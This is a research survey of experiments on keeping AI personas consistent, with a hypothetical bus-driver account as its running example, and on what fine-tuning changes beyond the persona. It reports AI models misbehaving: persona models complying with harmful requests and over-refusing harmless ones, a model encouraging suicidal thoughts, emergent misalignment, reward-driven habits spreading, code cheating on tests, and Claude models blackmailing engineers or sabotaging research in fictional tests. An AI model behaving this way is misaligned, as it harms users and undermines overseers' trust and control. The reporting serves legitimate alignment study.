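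But people post for an audience. The driver might say in a survey that the new timetable is an improvement and never admit it online, so a twin with the right opinion could still write a post that the driver wouldn't. The mega-study's correlations were also lower on political questions and on questions where people feel pressure to give a respectable answer, and a lot of social media is about such topics.

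The survey results apply most directly when somebody asks the account about a subject the driver has never mentioned. A model with the driver's style would probably give a sensible, well-informed and fairly average opinion in a convincing voice.

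## Conversation experiments on whether a persona stays consistent

A survey twin answers each question once, without anyone arguing with it, but an account has to stay the same person as it keeps talking. It can fail in at least three ways. Suppose the bus driver's account is replying in a thread about the fare rise. It may drift over many turns, so that after forty replies it is writing polite, well-organised paragraphs that no longer sound like the driver. It may contradict itself, saying that the driver's daughter is in Leeds in one reply and in Hull in another. Or the surrounding conversation may change its stance, so that it supports the fare rise as soon as somebody posts an argument for it.

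An account can have one of these problems without the others, so a single consistency score can mislead. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, use three scores, with a second language model as the judge. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona description. Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with every earlier one:

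line-to-line = 1/(T − 1) × Σₜ minᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

Here T is the number of replies, and J is 1 if the judge finds two replies compatible and 0 if not. Because the formula takes the minimum, a reply scores 0 if it conflicts with anything said earlier. For the third score, the judge answers a set of questions about the persona from the conversation so far and checks those answers against the description.

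Suppose the driver's description doesn't mention where the daughter lives, and the account places her in Leeds in its third reply and in Hull in its eighth. Over ten replies, prompt-to-line consistency is 10/10 and line-to-line consistency is 8/9. An account that turned into a cheerful assistant in its first reply and stayed that way would have high line-to-line consistency but low prompt-to-line consistency, because its replies wouldn't contradict each other but would sound little like the driver.

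### Asking the same question at different points

To measure drift, researchers put the same question to a model at several points in a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt was an instruction to always reply in French. To test whether the chatbot still did so in round five, they took the conversation up to that point, replaced the other copy's next message with "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and ran language-detection software on the answer. They didn't add the question to the original conversation, so it couldn't affect later rounds.

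The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, each with a probe question and a scoring program, and averaged the results of 200 conversations. Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. It also began to follow the instructions given to its conversation partner, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages, so a gloomy persona talking to a joyful one would tend to become more cheerful.

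Li and colleagues suspected the attention step, in which a model gives every token in its context a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. They found that the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies, after the partner's new message had arrived. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have depended only on context length, so a 300-token prompt would have received half the attention in a context of 600 tokens and a tenth in a context of 3,000. Their theoretical explanation is that a model's own text stays within a narrow region of its internal representations, while somebody else's text widens that region.

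This explanation, called attention decay, is still a hypothesis. Li and colleagues showed that attention to the prompt and how closely the model follows it decline together, but not that one causes the other. They also illustrated the attention pattern with one component of a 7-billion-parameter model, while the drift test used a 70-billion-parameter model. Their split-softmax method, which increases attention to the system prompt, balanced stability and general performance better than repeating the prompt did. That fits the hypothesis, but strengthening a prompt might reduce drift regardless of its cause.

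Probe questions can also miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models kept answering direct questions in character while the persona faded from their unprompted behaviour. For example, the driver's account might still give a furious answer when asked directly about the council, even though its last ten replies had been reasonable.

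### Role-play and practical requests over 100 rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models in much longer conversations. Seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each played eight fictional characters, such as Michael Scott and HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In persona-directed conversations, the user asked the character about itself, such as what its favourite book was. In goal-oriented conversations, the user made requests that real people had put to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and added test questions at each point.

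Style, knowledge of the character and staying in character all declined faster in the goal-oriented conversations, even after the researchers accounted for the number of tokens in each kind of conversation. Answers to questions about the character's background got worse at about the same rate in both.

Over the conversations, the characters' scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used software to find word patterns that separated a character's answers from the plain model's, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston. By the end of the conversations, the software found 41% fewer of these patterns. All the conversations fitted in the models' context windows, so the models could still read the system prompt. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

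These results suggest that the bus-driver account is more likely to drift out of character when answering practical questions, such as the quickest way to the hospital or the time of the last bus back, than when arguing about fares. But few accounts will have 100 rounds with one person, and the conversations in the experiments were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot use. If the account's software builds a new context for each thread, the persona also starts each thread at full strength. Contradictions between threads are then the bigger danger, because the model has no access to what it wrote in another thread unless retrieval supplies it.

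The models also followed ordinary instructions less well with a persona than without one. This gap closed during persona-directed conversations, but only because the models were reverting to the plain assistant. On a stricter test with exact requirements, such as using four different coordinating conjunctions, models with personas were less accurate in most rounds and got steadily worse in goal-oriented conversations.

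The safety results changed in a similar way. At the start, models with personas were more likely than plain ones to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more harmful requests, moving closer to the plain model's behaviour. In persona-directed conversations, they also refused more harmless ones. Gemma 3 27B, playing a character called Mary Sibley, at first helped a user stage a massacre for a television programme, but refused after 102 rounds. An operator who tests only a fresh account would see its worst behaviour on harmful requests but could miss the later rise in refusals of harmless ones.

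A language model rated most of the answers. One of the researchers checked 250 of its ratings and found substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The user's messages were written or chosen in advance, so nobody in these conversations reacted to the character or tried to argue it out of an opinion.

### What changes inside the model

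In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default Assistant character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five system prompts per role, for 1,200 answers per role. They then averaged the model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it writes, over only the answers in which it had taken on the role, and separately over answers given with no role.

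The direction in which the roles differed most had reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the end with the consultants. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis":

a = (average activations as the default Assistant) − (average activations across the roles)

The position of a reply with activations h along this axis is (h · a) / ‖a‖, with higher values meaning more Assistant-like replies. When this position was tracked through conversations, coding and how-to questions kept a model near the Assistant end, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature moved it away. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved so far from the Assistant end that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

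"Persona drift" in that work means leaving the default Assistant, whereas the characters in *Persistent Personas?* drifted back to it. The two findings are compatible. If practical tasks move a model towards the Assistant, a series of recipe requests should weaken a character faster than an interview about the character's life would. This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues didn't follow assigned characters through long conversations. The traits least like the Assistant in Llama 3.3 70B included "petty", "sarcastic" and "flippant", so an irritable bus driver is probably far from the Assistant persona that the model tends to return to.

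Lu and colleagues could also stop the drift. With activation capping, software checks the position p during writing and, if it falls below a limit τ, moves it back:

h′ = h + (τ − p) × a/‖a‖

This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. It would weaken the bus driver persona, though, because it pushes the model towards the Assistant. An operator might instead hold the model near a direction for the driver, but that requires access to the model's activations, which companies selling closed models don't normally give. A fixed representation of the persona may not be enough either. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) supplies the persona as a list of 384 numbers, and replies still became more generic as the conversation grew unless a second stage renewed the persona. The list also tended to preserve a persona's broad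 politics but lose exceptions, such as the driver's calm about parking.

These experiments don't make clear whether drift comes from a conversation's length or its content. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" after a long, real coding session and again after meaningless filler of the same length. One model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the coding session. After the real session, 17 of 23 models were judged at least 0.30 points less like their usual assistant persona on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift had often appeared by the first measurement instead of building up gradually.

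Length alone can't explain that difference, but shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the exact history doesn't seem to matter much. The result seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model near the Assistant, but they measured models during a task, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question.

A model's style in conversation can depend on whom it is talking to. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, it ended up in its own characteristic style whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their styles became more alike, but some models changed more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The models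 were given only the role of supporter or opponent, without a detailed persona. Still, an AI account that often argues with other AI accounts could start to sound like them, and its operator wouldn't discover this by testing the account alone.

### Whether training makes a persona steadier

Since an adapter doesn't weaken as a conversation grows, a fine-tuned persona should drift less. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) tested this in simulated public meetings. They built digital twins of judges, board members and councillors using 1.72 million words from recordings of the District of Columbia's appeals court, a Virginia school board and a New Zealand district council. The prompted twins had a profile, sample remarks and statistics such as how often the person asks questions. The fine-tuned twins had the same prompt plus QLoRA training on the transcripts. The researchers ran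 three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, each with and without labels for what a speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion.

A classifier trained on the real speakers then assigned each remark by a twin to one of them. Speaker attribution is the share of remarks assigned to the right person, and drift is the change in that share from the first tenth of a meeting to the last, so a fall from 30% to 20% is a drift of −0.10. Ignoring the sign, average drift was 0.128 for the prompted twins and 0.080 for the fine-tuned ones. It was smaller after fine-tuning in 12 of 18 comparisons.

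Most of that gain came from the court. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 2.5 72B drifted a great deal there when prompted and much less when fine-tuned:

| Appeals-court twins | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, with labels | −0.448 | 0.127 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, without labels | −0.383 | −0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, one setting | −0.302 | 0.160 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, other setting | −0.353 | 0.109 |

These four rows account for nearly two-thirds of the prompted twins' total drift. Across the other 14 comparisons, average drift was slightly higher after fine-tuning (about 0.07) than with prompting (about 0.06). Fine-tuning therefore seems to have prevented some large collapses, but there is little sign that it made personas steadier in general.

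Fine-tuning didn't uniformly improve the other consistency measure, which uses a separate classifier for each speaker to test only whether a remark could be that person's. On this measure, average drift grew after fine-tuning for GPT-OSS-120B, from −0.02 to 0.14 with labels and from −0.06 to 0.07 without. It grew slightly for Qwen and hardly changed for Llama.

Much of the fine-tuned twins' drift was positive, meaning they became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because the training examples all included earlier dialogue, so the models had not been trained on meetings with no dialogue yet. Positive drift counts as inconsistency in an absolute drift score, but an operator would mind it much less than a persona that fades. The fine-tuned twins were also more recognisable overall. Without labels, their attribution was between 0.23 and 0.31,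 compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for the prompted twins, so their stability didn't come from being equally bland throughout.

The set-up also limits what the experiment can show about attention decay. All the twins could read only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so a growing transcript can't have drawn their attention away from the prompt. The prompted twins more likely declined because the recent remarks were all machine-written, and each twin continued from slightly worse examples than the one before.

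Fine-tuned twins still needed a system prompt. When Merrill and Srivastava removed it from twins trained with labels, attribution fell from 0.45 to 0.22. But removing only the behavioural statistics from the prompt raised attribution to 0.61, so a shorter description may work better than a long one after fine-tuning.

Training of this kind teaches a model to predict the next real remark but doesn't penalize it for contradicting something said forty turns ago. Abdulhai and colleagues added a penalty with reinforcement learning. Their model held whole conversations as a patient, a student or a chat partner. A judge model scored each reply for consistency, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. Inconsistency fell by more than 55%. The comparison prompts already reminded the model to stay in its role, and the researchers had it rewrite a reply when it forgot, so the gain is on top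 of careful prompting.

The same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the final score, which the researchers report for prompt-to-line consistency. A model can score well by mentioning its description at every opportunity, and the score doesn't show whether line-to-line contradictions fell as much. It can also penalise a change that ought to happen. A simulated patient with depression shouldn't be cured by one kind remark, but after months of successful treatment they should no longer be exactly as the prompt described.

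### Reminders and memory

Most operators can't retrain a model every time it drifts, but they can send it the persona again. Leins and colleagues compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each conversation, the model gave 14 replies as a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms in the latest part of the conversation, giving a total between 0 and 54. A falling total meant the student's ADHD was becoming less visible.

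The software either reminded the model to follow its persona, sent the full description again, or had another model write an instruction about the behaviours that had changed. It intervened either on a fixed schedule or only when the ratings had moved past a threshold.

| What the model received | When | First score | Last score | Slowing of later drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
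| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every method helped, but none stopped the drift. Acting only when drift passed a threshold was no better overall than acting on a fixed schedule, and it meant the persona had already changed before any correction.

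The 87% describes only the rate of decline after the eighth message, when the first correction could come, so the score could still fall from 26.6 to 18.9 overall. After that message, it fell by about 0.32 points per check, or 1.6 points over the remaining five checks. The other 6 points or so were lost before any correction. An operator might therefore do better to send the first reminder much earlier, though the experiment didn't test that.

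The specific instruction also had an advantage in the scoring, because the model writing it received the judges' ratings on the same 18 items that later determined the result. The instruction was meant to keep the student's behaviour as it was in the first four messages, so it would not have corrected a persona that was wrong from the start. Some of the decline may also be natural, since the friend's later messages gave the student less reason to mention symptoms.

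The effect of a reminder was brief. The software showed it to the model for one reply and then removed it. When the reminder was the full description, given on a fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.82 points on average between checks that had a reminder and fell by 5.19 between checks that didn't. For an account, the simple solution is to put the description near the end of the context before every reply, which uses some extra tokens.

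Ding and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect with a single short exchange that restated the assistant's identity and showed the kind of answer wanted. It restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they tried it on, and the effect did not measurably fade over the stretch they tested. But results with placebo exchanges suggested that much of the effect was a general reset, so interrupting the conversation may help whatever the interruption contains. The exchange also restored the default assistant, which should be easier than restoring an assigned persona such as a bus driver.

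Where the persona appears in the context also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents whose system-level instructions no longer include the persona, although the conversation still contains plenty of it. The model can keep referring to the persona while speaking as the default assistant. Old posts in the driver's voice are therefore a poor substitute for instructing the model to be the driver.

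Memory designs go further than reminders by rewriting the persona as the conversation develops. In the AI YOU Town system, Lin and colleagues keep a short record of the persona's identity, style, values and recent commitments, which a model updates every ten turns. The model that writes the replies reads this record and the recent messages instead of the whole conversation. Over 100 turns with the eight characters from *Persistent Personas?*, this method scored 4.48 out of 5 for fidelity, compared with 3.61 for a fixed prompt with the full history. In a 100-turn game of Werewolf, where players accuse and deceive one another, it reduced drift in personality traits for three of four models. Drift fell most for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.036 to 0.008, but rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.013 to 0.015.

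The comparison doesn't isolate memory as the cause, because the refreshed version had both an updated record and a much shorter history, while the fixed version had neither. If old messages dilute the persona, deleting them might help even without memory. Lin and colleagues did remove the memory in a separate test, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.628 to 0.417, but that test measured how well the model answered questions about earlier conversations. It shows that memory helps a model recall facts, such as where the daughter lives. Finding out whether memory also keeps a persona in character would require testing two more versions, one with a fixed prompt and only the recent messages, and one with an updated record and the full history.

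An updated record can also preserve mistakes. If the driver's account gives some polite replies just before an update, the model may record that the driver is polite, and later replies will be consistent with the error. Keeping the original description fixed and storing only new facts and commitments in the record would reduce this risk.

### When a persona changes its mind

All the drift experiments treat change as failure. A change of opinion is harder to judge, because a reply in a thread is supposed to respond to what other people have said. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a simulated user's opinion depends on the last message before it. The researchers collected 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama, hid the target user's last message, and had a language model predict whether that user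 was for, against or neutral. The prediction matched the stance in the hidden message 78% of the time, although a language model had also labelled that stance.

The researchers then changed the other person's last message and repeated the prediction. They scored opposition as −1, neutrality as 0 and support as 1.

| Change to the other person's message | Average shift | Relative to the original average of 0.179 |
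|---|---|---|
| Same content in different words | −0.007 | −4.0% |
| Fuller explanation | +0.031 | +17.5% |
| Added arguments in favour | +0.080 | +44.8% |
| Replaced with a meme | +0.088 | +49.3% |

The percentages make the shifts look larger than they are because the original average was close to neutral. A rise of 0.080 counts as 44.8%, but it is equivalent to 8 users in 100 moving one step towards support and the rest not moving. The four methods ranked in the same order in another 1,200 conversations about nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and SpaceX's share offering.

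Rewording had so little effect that the result is reassuring, since a change of wording alone shouldn't change anybody's opinion. But these results are averages, so the shift would also be zero if 10 users in 100 had become more supportive and 10 less. In the meme condition, users did move in both directions, and some turned against the model they were discussing.

Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the shifts with real changes of opinion, so their results can't show whether the simulated users were too easily persuaded. Perhaps 8 in 100 real users would also have shifted after reading good arguments, and a simulation in which nobody shifted would then be less accurate. The model also knew little about each user beyond what they had written in the thread, so it makes sense for it to give the latest message a lot of weight.

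For a digital twin, the standard has to be what the real person would do. Let s be a stance before an argument and s′ the stance after it. The twin is faithful when

s′(twin) − s(twin) ≈ s′(person) − s(person)

and that difference may be zero, small or large. To measure it, researchers would ask people for an opinion, show them an argument, ask again, and put their twins through the same steps. They would also need a group who saw no argument, because people change some answers anyway, as the repeated surveys showed. None of these conversation experiments includes such a comparison.

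For now, the best guide to whether a change of opinion is a fault is the reason for it. If the council publishes figures showing that the evening buses run empty, the driver might well stop asking for later services, since someone with thirty years in the job would have seen the empty seats. The same concession would be a fault if the driver made it only because a stranger had demanded it six times or because the thread had grown long. For an invented driver, the operator has to decide in the brief which opinions are open to argument and what evidence would count.

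A justified change of opinion also has to last. With a fixed prompt, the account would concede the point on Tuesday, then demand later buses again in a new thread on Wednesday. A fine-tuned account would probably do the same until somebody retrained it. Retrieval or an updated record could preserve the concession, but it could just as easily preserve one that a stranger got through persistence alone, so the operator should check changes of opinion before the software saves them.

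## Experiments on what fine-tuning changes beyond the persona

An adapter trained on the bus driver's posts stays active when somebody asks the account about vaccines or a suspicious email. Researchers study what else such training changes by fine-tuning a model on narrow data and testing it on things the data didn't cover. Some train on one subject and test on another, such as medical questions and then home repairs. Others use the system prompt to train the model as one character, then test it as a different character or with no character.

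Fine-tuning effects that spread to other subjects matter most for a single account, because it keeps the same system prompt and gets questions on all kinds of subjects. When an operator runs several personas on one fine-tuned model, it matters whether the effects also appear under other system prompts.

Either test needs a comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless data. After *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on school maths problems, film reviews and code, attempts to get harmful answers from the models succeeded more often. Adding harmful examples to the training data made this worse. If a model becomes less safe after training on angry posts, some of the damage may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than the anger.

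### Narrow training with broad effects

In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models went on to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. Their control experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), used nearly the same code but presented it as material for a security course. Models trained on that version showed little of the broad misalignment. Both sets of examples contained the bad code, so the apparent reason for writing it seems to have made the difference.

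Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, can be used to measure such a change of character. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the researchers calculated them much like the Assistant Axis, by taking the difference between a model's activations under system prompts for an evil character and under system prompts for a kind one.

If narrow fine-tuning moves the model's activations in the evil direction on unrelated questions, the model has become more like the evil character in general. The researchers found broad shifts of this kind and argued that they could explain emergent misalignment.

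*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether such a shift causes the behaviour it accompanies. It identified a small set of directions in the model's activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common and that were already present before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a misalignment rate of 27.7%, but removing these directions throughout training reduced the rate to 0%. Adding them to a model without such training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something the model already contains. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also increased the broad misalignment.

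*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined which features, or recognisable ideas, training on harmful data strengthens inside four models. The strengthened features included sarcasm, deception and manipulation, while features connected with being an assistant became weaker. Strengthening individual features in normal models was enough to produce misalignment rates of up to 62%. The experiment started with harmful data and found that sarcasm features grew, so it doesn't show that training a grumpy persona on sarcastic posts would make a model deceptive.

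Some researchers think personas aren't needed to explain emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues for explaining it through the training data, by measuring how similar the base model's internal representations of different texts are. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning harmed alignment more on some test questions than on others, and that the activations a question produced before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This result is compatible with both the persona explanation and the training-data one. Because the effect varies by question, an operator who tries only a few could miss the ones that produce misaligned answers, and misalignment rates from experiments with different questions aren't comparable.

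Asking a fine-tuned model about itself cannot replace testing its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems.

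### Predicting the spread to other subjects

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether the amount of spread follows a rule. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. They then measured how often the same trait appeared on other subjects. The two rates were closely related:

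Φ⁻¹(rate on other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. In an invented example where α is −0.5 and β is 0.7, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on another subject about 58% of the time, because −0.5 + 0.7 × 1 is 0.2, which converts back to 58%. If weaker training lowered the medical rate to 50%, the other rate would fall to about 31%.

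For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and from different companies fell on roughly the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results of a model they had left out of the calculation, the predictions typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the adapter's rank mostly moved a model along its line, so an operator who trains more gently would get less unwanted spread but also less of the intended behaviour. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that misalignment rose steadily with adapter rank in models that process both images and text. The two findings can be reconciled if a higher rank makes a model learn everything in the training data more strongly, including the harmful part. In the vision-language experiments, a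 training set with only 10% harmful data still caused substantial misalignment.

The choice of layers made more difference. Mukherjee and colleagues trained either the first three layers of the model or the last three. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 with the first three and 0.37 with the last three. Training only the last three gave a lower β for all ten pairs of subjects. An operator could try training a persona adapter on only the last three layers, though the team didn't check whether three layers are enough to learn a person's voice.

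Flattery was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. Flattery may be a general way of responding that applies to any question, while unsafe advice depends more on the subject.

### A habit that escaped from one persona

The clearest case of a trait spreading from one persona to others comes from a deployed product, ChatGPT. It used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, created with a system prompt, and OpenAI also trained its models to perform that personality well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models then began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

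The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which makes these mentions nearly 80 times as common per response with the personality as without it. OpenAI traced the habit to the reward for being nerdy that it used in training. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem with neither word.

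OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning doesn't confine a habit to the condition that produced it, and reusing the model's own answers as training data can spread the habit further. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many mentions of goblins, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

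The habit persisted after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against creature words to its coding tool, Codex. The investigation didn't include a second training run without the reward, which would have been the best test of the explanation. Still, a general rise in the popularity of goblins would not easily explain why the mentions were so concentrated in one personality.

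### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to explain why some trained habits appear only under one prompt while others also appear under different prompts. They propose that a model's default persona, the helpful Assistant, still influences it when it plays another persona. In their account, if the persona active during training is close to the default, training changes what all the personas share, so the new behaviour appears in all of them. If that persona is far from the default, training mostly changes something specific to it.

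To test this, they trained adapters for four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about maths problems, agreeing with users' sums, and writing code that cheats on its tests. They trained each behaviour under 15 different system prompts in two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", a journalist, an angel, an amnesiac and a string of gibberish. For each model they calculated

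narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 55% under the other prompts has a narrowness of 5 points, so the habit has spread widely. If it mentions them in 2% of answers under the other prompts, its narrowness is 58 points.

Before any training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They fed the model 10,000 web texts with the prompt and again without a system prompt, averaged the activations for each condition, and defined distance as one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages. Greater distance correlated with narrower spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The correlation varied between behaviours, and they recommend using distance only to compare prompts with one another.

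Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues is evidence against one explanation of this correlation that doesn't involve personas. The explanation is that a strange prompt is easy to recognise, so the model may simply learn to produce the behaviour when it sees the strange words. The researchers trained Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with the same short system prompt, and then asked it general questions outside finance. The last column shows a version with an added penalty.

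| System prompt during training | Misaligned answers under that prompt | Under other prompts | Under other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 4.6% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 3.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| An alchemist's artificial creature | 67.0% | 27.7% | 2.4% |

Almost all of the misalignment spread beyond the random code prompt, even though a random code is as recognisable as any text could be. The only prompt that described a character confined the misalignment best, though a good deal still spread. This evidence is suggestive, since it comes from one character and three other texts.

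Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance deliberately. They took the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, which describes a playful, nerdy mentor, and trained the model to respond to web texts under it as it would with no system prompt. Then they trained the usual behaviours under the mentor prompt. If any extra training loosens the link between a prompt and a behaviour, the choice of character to imitate shouldn't matter. The table shows how narrow three behaviours were after different preparation.

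| Preparation | Distance from default | Goblins | Agreeing with wrong sums | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor imitates the amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor imitates the competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Unrelated character imitates the amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

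Imitating the default broadened the spread most for all three behaviours. Preparing an unrelated character barely changed the mentor's distance, and its effects went in different directions. This is the strongest evidence against extra training being the only cause, although it probably explains some of the fall in the wrong-sums column.

It leaves open another possibility, that a model trained to respond to the mentor prompt as if it had no prompt may just have learned to ignore that prompt. Later training under the mentor prompt would then amount to training with no prompt, so the behaviour would appear everywhere. This result would be close to what the Persona Hierarchy Model predicts, but explaining it wouldn't require a shared persona inside the model.

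The results for goblin mentions under the mentor prompt also complicate the comparison with OpenAI. Without preparation, the mentions mostly stayed confined to the prompt under which Zhao and colleagues had trained them, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on much larger models and reused the models' answers in later training, and either difference could explain why goblin mentions spread more widely in its models.

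The penalty in the earlier table is a practical result of this work. It discourages the model from changing how it answers when there is no system prompt:

loss = persona training loss + KL(original model ‖ model in training)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' token probabilities differ, and is calculated only on answers given without a system prompt. A simpler version mixes the original model's own answers into the training data. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to mention goblins when prompted as "a helpful assistant", this mixture reduced the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.0%. Under the training prompt, the rate rose from 56.0% to 62.7%.

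However, the penalty doesn't confine a behaviour to the subject it was trained on. The models in the financial-advice experiment still gave misaligned answers to general questions under their training prompt about 60% of the time or more. An account always runs under its training prompt, so the penalty would protect other personas on the same model but not the account's own answers on other subjects, such as vaccines.

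### When training spreads too little

When developers want a change to spread beyond the training examples, it often spreads too little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the behaviour of older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional tests. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in scenarios closely resembling the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

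The researchers then had the assistant explain its values in the training examples as well as act on them, which reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 3%. They also trained the model on conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model improved as much as it had with 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and it also did better on a separate, broader audit. When the researchers left out the step that rewrote each answer to fit Claude's principles, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%.

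Training on texts about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AIs, also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%, although the texts didn't describe the test situations. The model learned facts about its character more reliably from documents than from conversations with the same content.

The problem also affects newer models. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team now works on predicting how training will affect a model's alignment.

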